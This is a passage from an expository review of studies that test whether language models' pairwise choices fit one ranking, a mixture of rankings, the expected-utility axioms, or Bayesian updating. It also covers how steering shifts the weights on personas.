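*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight language models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters on four tasks. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more residents, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, sampled several answers each time, and labelled the options with random letters.

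One ranking with independent errors from a common distribution implies strong stochastic transitivity, so Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of it. For example, if a model takes A over B 70 percent of the time, B over C 80 percent and A over C only 60 percent, the shortfall is 0.2. To estimate how much shortfall would arise by chance in a finite sample, they fitted a curve that predicts each choice from the difference between the two items' overall win rates, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it.

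The real shortfalls were larger than chance would explain for all 28 combinations of model and task, even when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. The typical excess ranged from a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. GPT-OSS 20B produced a clear cycle. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

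The controls don't fully rule out a single ranking. Suppose a model has logit utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and adds 0.8 to whichever option comes first. If the questions list A before B, and C before both, the model chooses A over B 86 percent of the time, B over C 55 percent and A over C 77 percent. Strong transitivity requires at least 86 percent for A over C, so the model fails the test when the order is fixed. Averaging over both orders solves this problem, but the averaged data also combine the four wordings, and each wording might bring out a different ranking. A model with one ranking per wording and a bias towards the first option could therefore fail both versions of the test.

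The random letters have a similar problem. In the published procedure, each pair gets two letters and keeps them in all eight conditions, so a model biased toward certain letters would favour an item in some pairs but not in others. The test also doesn't rule out a single ranking in which some options have noisier utilities than others. It is good evidence against the simplest single-utility model, but not against every model with one ranking.

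### Counting the rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. Each ranking k has a weight and its own score θᵢₖ for every item, and it chooses i over j with probability

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))

where αₖ is the chance that the model ignores the scores and tosses a coin. They included the coin because language models faced with a hard moral choice often refuse to answer or announce that they are picking at random.

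The effective number of rankings summarizes the weights and equals the exponential of their entropy. Two rankings count as 2 if their weights are equal, and as about 1.4 if their weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
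| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

(An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly.)

DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 on the moral dilemmas is close to the maximum of five, so the true number of rankings could be higher. The estimate is also uncertain because, in simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

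Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking on the same dilemmas. It protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Human answers fit three rankings. The ranking with the most weight, 59 percent, resembles Gemma 4's. Another, with 26 percent, protects doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women.

A model can score 1.00 without behaving like one noisy maximizer. Gemma 4 scored 1.00 on the moral dilemmas but failed the strong-transitivity test there in every wording and order. OLMo 3 7B scored 1.00 on half-lives, where its shortfall was among the largest in the study. In these cases the fitted mixture used only one ranking, so something other than a mixture of rankings must explain the violations.

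The rankings don't always represent different goals, either. DeepSeek-R1 places Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. These rankings all answer the same factual question, so they differ on the facts. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and contrast it with the differences in values they see in the moral dilemmas.

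The best evidence for the mixture is its accuracy in predicting choices. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture and a single ranking to the rest, and predicted the missing choices. The mixture matched or beat the single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. It gained little or nothing on jokes and city populations, although several language models have effective numbers of rankings above 2 there, so some of the extra rankings in the table may not be real.

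Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could produce similar patterns, and that nobody has yet checked the rankings against the models' reasoning or internal activations. Each question was a separate prompt, so their data can't distinguish the draw-once rule from the redraw rule. The data also can't show that the component agents maximize expected utility, because none of the options was a lottery. Finally, they sampled at each model's default temperature. A default below 1 would have exaggerated the majorities and hidden some minority rankings.

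### Testing for any mixture of rankings

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether any mixture of rankings could fit a model's choices. The model read short descriptions of two moral violations and said which was morally worse. The violations were of seven kinds, including unfairness, disloyalty and physical cruelty. In one pair, a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike, and the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

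Wasson and colleagues wrote out the 21 possible pairs of seven violations at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. Across five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast), this made 60 sets. The researchers read the choice probabilities directly from each model's first output token at a temperature of 1, so there was no sampling error. This method requires an immediate answer, so none of the models reasoned first.

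With seven options, the triangle condition isn't sufficient, so they checked by computer whether some weighting of all 5,040 rankings reproduced each set exactly.

| What the choices had to fit | Separate sets (of 60) | Pooled data for each model (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 | 4 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90 percent of the time on every pair | 8 | 0 |
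| Some mixture of rankings | 13 | 4 |

GPT-5.2 was the most orderly model. It met the weak single-ranking standard in 10 of its 12 sets, the decisive one in 6 and the mixture standard in 5. No mixture fitted any of the sets from Gemini or Llama.

The mixture test is strict when the probabilities are exact. If a model takes A over B and B over C 99 percent of the time each, a mixture of rankings has to take A over C at least 98 percent of the time. A model that did so 95 percent of the time would fail, even though its choices almost always follow one ranking. The 47 failures may therefore include near misses, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't show.

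Reversing the order of the options also changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. Each comparison covered one model at one severity level, with the same 21 questions asked in both orders. At one severity level, Grok treated physical cruelty as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, the results for four of the five models fitted both a single weak ranking and a mixture. The pooled rankings were nearly identical across these models, with physical cruelty worst and disloyalty least serious. Gemini's pooled choices fitted a mixture, although none of its separate sets did.

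Averaging mixtures always gives another mixture, but the average can also be a mixture when the choices being averaged fit none. Suppose a model takes whichever option comes first 90 percent of the time, and the questions list A before B, B before C, and C before A. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A then sum to 2.7, above the triangle condition's limit of 2. With the options in each question reversed, they sum to 0.3, below the minimum of 1. The average of the two sums is 1.5, which a mixture can produce, even though this model has no rankings.

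### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Chawla and colleagues reject a single ranking in favor of several, but in Wasson and colleagues' data a single ranking fits almost three times as often as a mixture. The results differ mainly because the two groups define a single ranking differently. Chawla and colleagues assume that errors around the ranking are independent and of a common size, so a larger gap between two options must produce a more decisive choice. Wasson and colleagues' weak standard requires only that the majority follow the ranking on every pair, however the errors vary.

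Both results can hold at once, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. Those choices satisfy weak transitivity but violate strong transitivity and the triangle condition.

Chawla and colleagues' single-ranking and five-ranking models are both mixtures of rankings in Wasson and colleagues' sense, because each draw of independent errors puts the options in some order. Choices that really fail Wasson and colleagues' mixture test therefore could not have come from any model that Chawla and colleagues fitted. Chawla and colleagues show that several rankings often predict better than one, which can be true even if several rankings don't fit perfectly. They also fitted their mixtures to choices pooled over wordings and orders, and Wasson and colleagues' results show that pooling can create the appearance of a mixture.

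For the posterior-weighted account, this means that a fixed set of weights at best describes a model's average behaviour. The failures Wasson and colleagues report arise within one prompt format and one order, where only the pair of violations changes. If the model does contain component agents with transitive preferences and draws among them, their weights must change from question to question.

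Changing weights would explain the failures, but weights that can change freely would explain any other result equally well. Two agents with opposite rankings can reproduce any pattern of choices between two options if the first agent's weight on each question is set to how often the model chooses the option that agent prefers. To test the account, researchers need to measure the weights separately from the choices they are meant to explain, or know in advance how a question should change them. The effect of option order is particularly hard for the account to explain, because swapping two options is no evidence that a different agent fits the context. A bias toward one position explains the effect at least as well.

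### Tests of the axioms

The studies described so far concern transitivity, but Tak and colleagues, whose frightened model appeared earlier, also tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped and checked whether the answer changed. For transitivity, they used sets of three options, such as telling a lie to save a life, telling a truth that causes a death, and staying silent with the same result. For continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five points, and checked whether the model switched from the sure $20 to the gamble exactly once.

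Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, across several model families. Telling a model to feel an emotion, or adding an emotion to its internal activations, modestly lowered its scores on the axioms, and stronger emotions lowered them more.

A model could pass the independence test and still show the Allais pattern. In Tak and colleagues' example, the model is told to maximize money and chooses between a 67 percent chance of $30 and a 67 percent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Any agent that likes money takes the $30 option, with or without the added chance of $10. Tak and colleagues also had the models always output their most probable token, which resembles the top-choice rule. With fixed weights, that rule satisfies independence in choices between two options, so a high score is not evidence against a mixture.

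In another experiment, which had a more worrying result, they asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell an item such as a mug and the highest price they would pay for it. People usually ask more to sell than they would pay to buy. Without any emotional prompt, every model tested did the opposite on average. A trader could sell the mug to such a model at its buying price, buy it back at the model's lower selling price and keep the difference.

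*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B. The models chose between investment portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another with an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. Buchanan and Foster presented each choice in both orders and corrected for position.

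All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk whenever one was available. When two comparisons implied a third, the third agreed at least 95 percent of the time in eleven models and 86 percent of the time in Claude 4.5 Haiku. A single utility function explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the preferences of the seven open-weight models. All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees.

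A mixture would also be transitive here, so this isn't strong evidence for a single maximizer. Suppose the component agents all like return and dislike risk, and differ only in their degree of risk aversion, as in Buchanan and Foster's utility function. When the agents disagree about two portfolios, the less risk-averse agents choose one and the more risk-averse agents choose the other. The agent with the weighted median risk aversion is therefore always in the majority, so the majority's choices match that agent's choices and can't form a cycle.

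Their test of irrelevant alternatives, a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries, is more informative. They added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the original two. No agent in a fixed mixture of risk-averse maximizers would choose it, so the odds between the original two should stay the same. The odds changed in all twelve models. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, where the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, where they changed by a factor of about 15.

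The inferior portfolio thus has an effect like that of the damp flat in the earlier example, which moved the weights although nobody wanted it. Buchanan and Foster suggest instead that the effect comes from sensitivity to position. Given two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models put an average of at least 95 percent of their probability on one label. But sensitivity to position and sensitivity to the inferior portfolio are less closely related than Buchanan and Foster say, since the correlation between the two scores across the twelve models is only about 0.24. Even a large change in the odds can leave a model preferring the same portfolio, and Buchanan and Foster found that the order of preference stayed fairly stable.

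A developer can also give a model a particular utility function for a narrow task. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices after training closely matched each level.

### Predictions that should not drift

The choice experiments don't measure how evidence moves the weights. One test of this uses the fact, noted earlier, that posterior weights stay the same on average, a property that makes them a martingale.

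When a language model continues a series of similar observations, its average prediction should stay the same as the series grows. In the earlier mixture of two noisy agents, the first pick is A with probability 0.55. The probability that the second pick is A rises to 0.664 after an A and falls to 0.411 after a B, but its average, weighted by the probability of each first pick, is still 0.55. If the average drifts as a model generates its own continuations, the model isn't updating as Bayes' rule requires.

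*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), by Falck and colleagues, introduced this test for language models. In one experiment, they gave a model 100 observations about a novel disease and had it generate 50 more, 80 times. Falck and colleagues compared the results with those of a true Bayesian predictor, found violations on several artificial tasks, and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

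Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly within one context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the context began with five answers the model had given to the question in separate runs.

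The early drift departs from both the draw-once rule and the redraw rule, since both keep the average constant from the first answer if each component agent gives its answers with the same probabilities every time. The later stability fits either rule, but it doesn't prove Bayesian updating, which requires a steady average, because other kinds of system can produce one too. To distinguish the two rules, a researcher would have to look within single runs, where an early answer helps predict later ones only under the draw-once rule.

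*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a related measure for models that reason about a question or read evidence on it. It checks whether a model's starting belief predicts which way the belief will move, which it shouldn't for a Bayesian. If beliefs that start high tend to rise further and beliefs that start low tend to fall, the model is entrenching its first opinion.

### Updating improves with size and reasoning

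Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested five families of language models that had been through pre-training only. Larger models, and those with better scores on common benchmarks, updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

Reasoning makes a bigger difference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models in three ways. First, they asked for probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books, both within one chat and across separate chats. The separate chats test whether one set of beliefs lies behind all of a model's answers, and a redraw system would fail this test if its agents disagreed. Second, they had models play twenty questions about animals. Third, they had models identify invented proteins from experimental results. The researchers chose the starting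 probabilities for the proteins and knew the probability of every result, so they could calculate the correct answer.

Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the protein task and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct answer even in problems with no exact solution.

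Training can also make language models' beliefs more Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on examples of belief updating. Researchers could read the models' prior and updated beliefs from their internal activations. These beliefs were consistent with Bayes' rule, and the updated beliefs didn't depend on the order of the evidence.

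These results concern beliefs about the world, such as which protein a sample contains. A posterior-weighted mixture also needs correct weights on its component agents. A model might calculate probabilities about the world perfectly and still shift from a bold persona to a cautious one when the wording changes. In Chawla and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3 reasoned before answering, but describing their answers to the moral dilemmas still required more than two effective rankings for each model.

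### How the weights on personas move

Bigelow and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about the weights on personas. Besides filling a model's context with a persona's answers, they changed its internal activations directly, a technique called steering. This involves adding a vector that points towards the persona, multiplied by a strength m. Their full equation is

log odds of the persona = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

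where N is the number of examples, b is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of each example, and a is the effect of steering. As before, α makes repeated examples count for less. Steering adds the same amount to the log odds however many examples the model has seen, so it acts like a change in the prior.

The equation also predicts when the persona takes over, which is the point where the log odds reach zero. Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the persona takes over after 16 examples, because √16 = 4. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 4 examples. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, the predicted and actual takeover points correlated at 0.97. Near that point, a small change in steering or context can change a model's behaviour abruptly.

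This fit is weaker evidence for Bayes' rule than the correlation suggests. Bigelow and colleagues estimated a, b, γ and α from the model's behaviour, so the fit shows that the log odds have the right general form, but not that each example moves them by the right amount. Checking that would require knowing how probable the same answers are under the persona and under the alternatives. All the examples in a context also supported a single persona, so the experiments don't show how a model weighs conflicting evidence. The equation also fitted averages over many answers better than individual answers.

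Steering also changes the mixture weights without giving the model any evidence. Steering a model partway through a task therefore has an effect like the overnight drift in the earlier example. An averaging mixture would abandon a plan it had good reason to keep, even if it processed all the real evidence correctly.
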